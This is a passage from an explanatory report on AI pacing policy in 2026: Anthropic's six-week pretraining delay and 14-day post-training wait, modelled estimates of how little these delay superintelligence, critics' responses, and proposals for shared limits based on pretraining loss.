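The responses to warning so far include two steps that Anthropic took in November 2026. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during the 14 days after training. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, contrasts those 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

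Two groups estimated how long such measures would delay the most dangerous systems. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) uses that project's model, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

| Measure | Lifland: median delay | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
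|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for automated AI research, 4 for nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months for automated AI research, 3.5–5 for nearly all white-collar work | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

In the model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones AI progress by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime and the training run can use the improved methods when it starts. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It also measures only the postponement, whereas Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of concentrated work on those could be worth more than the postponement itself. A waiting period slows progress more because it applies to every new AI model, though researchers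 can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly behind.

Critics found the commitments far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85. Amodei calls the 14-day wait a "first small step". He and his critics disagree mainly about response time. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that good choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would require many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. Even the longest delay in the table is less than half a year, which is shorter than either Amodei or Lifland says is needed.

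Companies could do more if they shared a trigger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company adopt "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measures, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For instance, loss does not measure what a model gains from later training, so a company could stay within the limit while its models kept improving.

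A shared limit would also have to allow for changes in the pace of AI progress. If companies had set a limit in 2025 that OpenAI's models would take seven years to reach at the old rate, the rate METR measured in 2026 would have left the companies one year to prepare.
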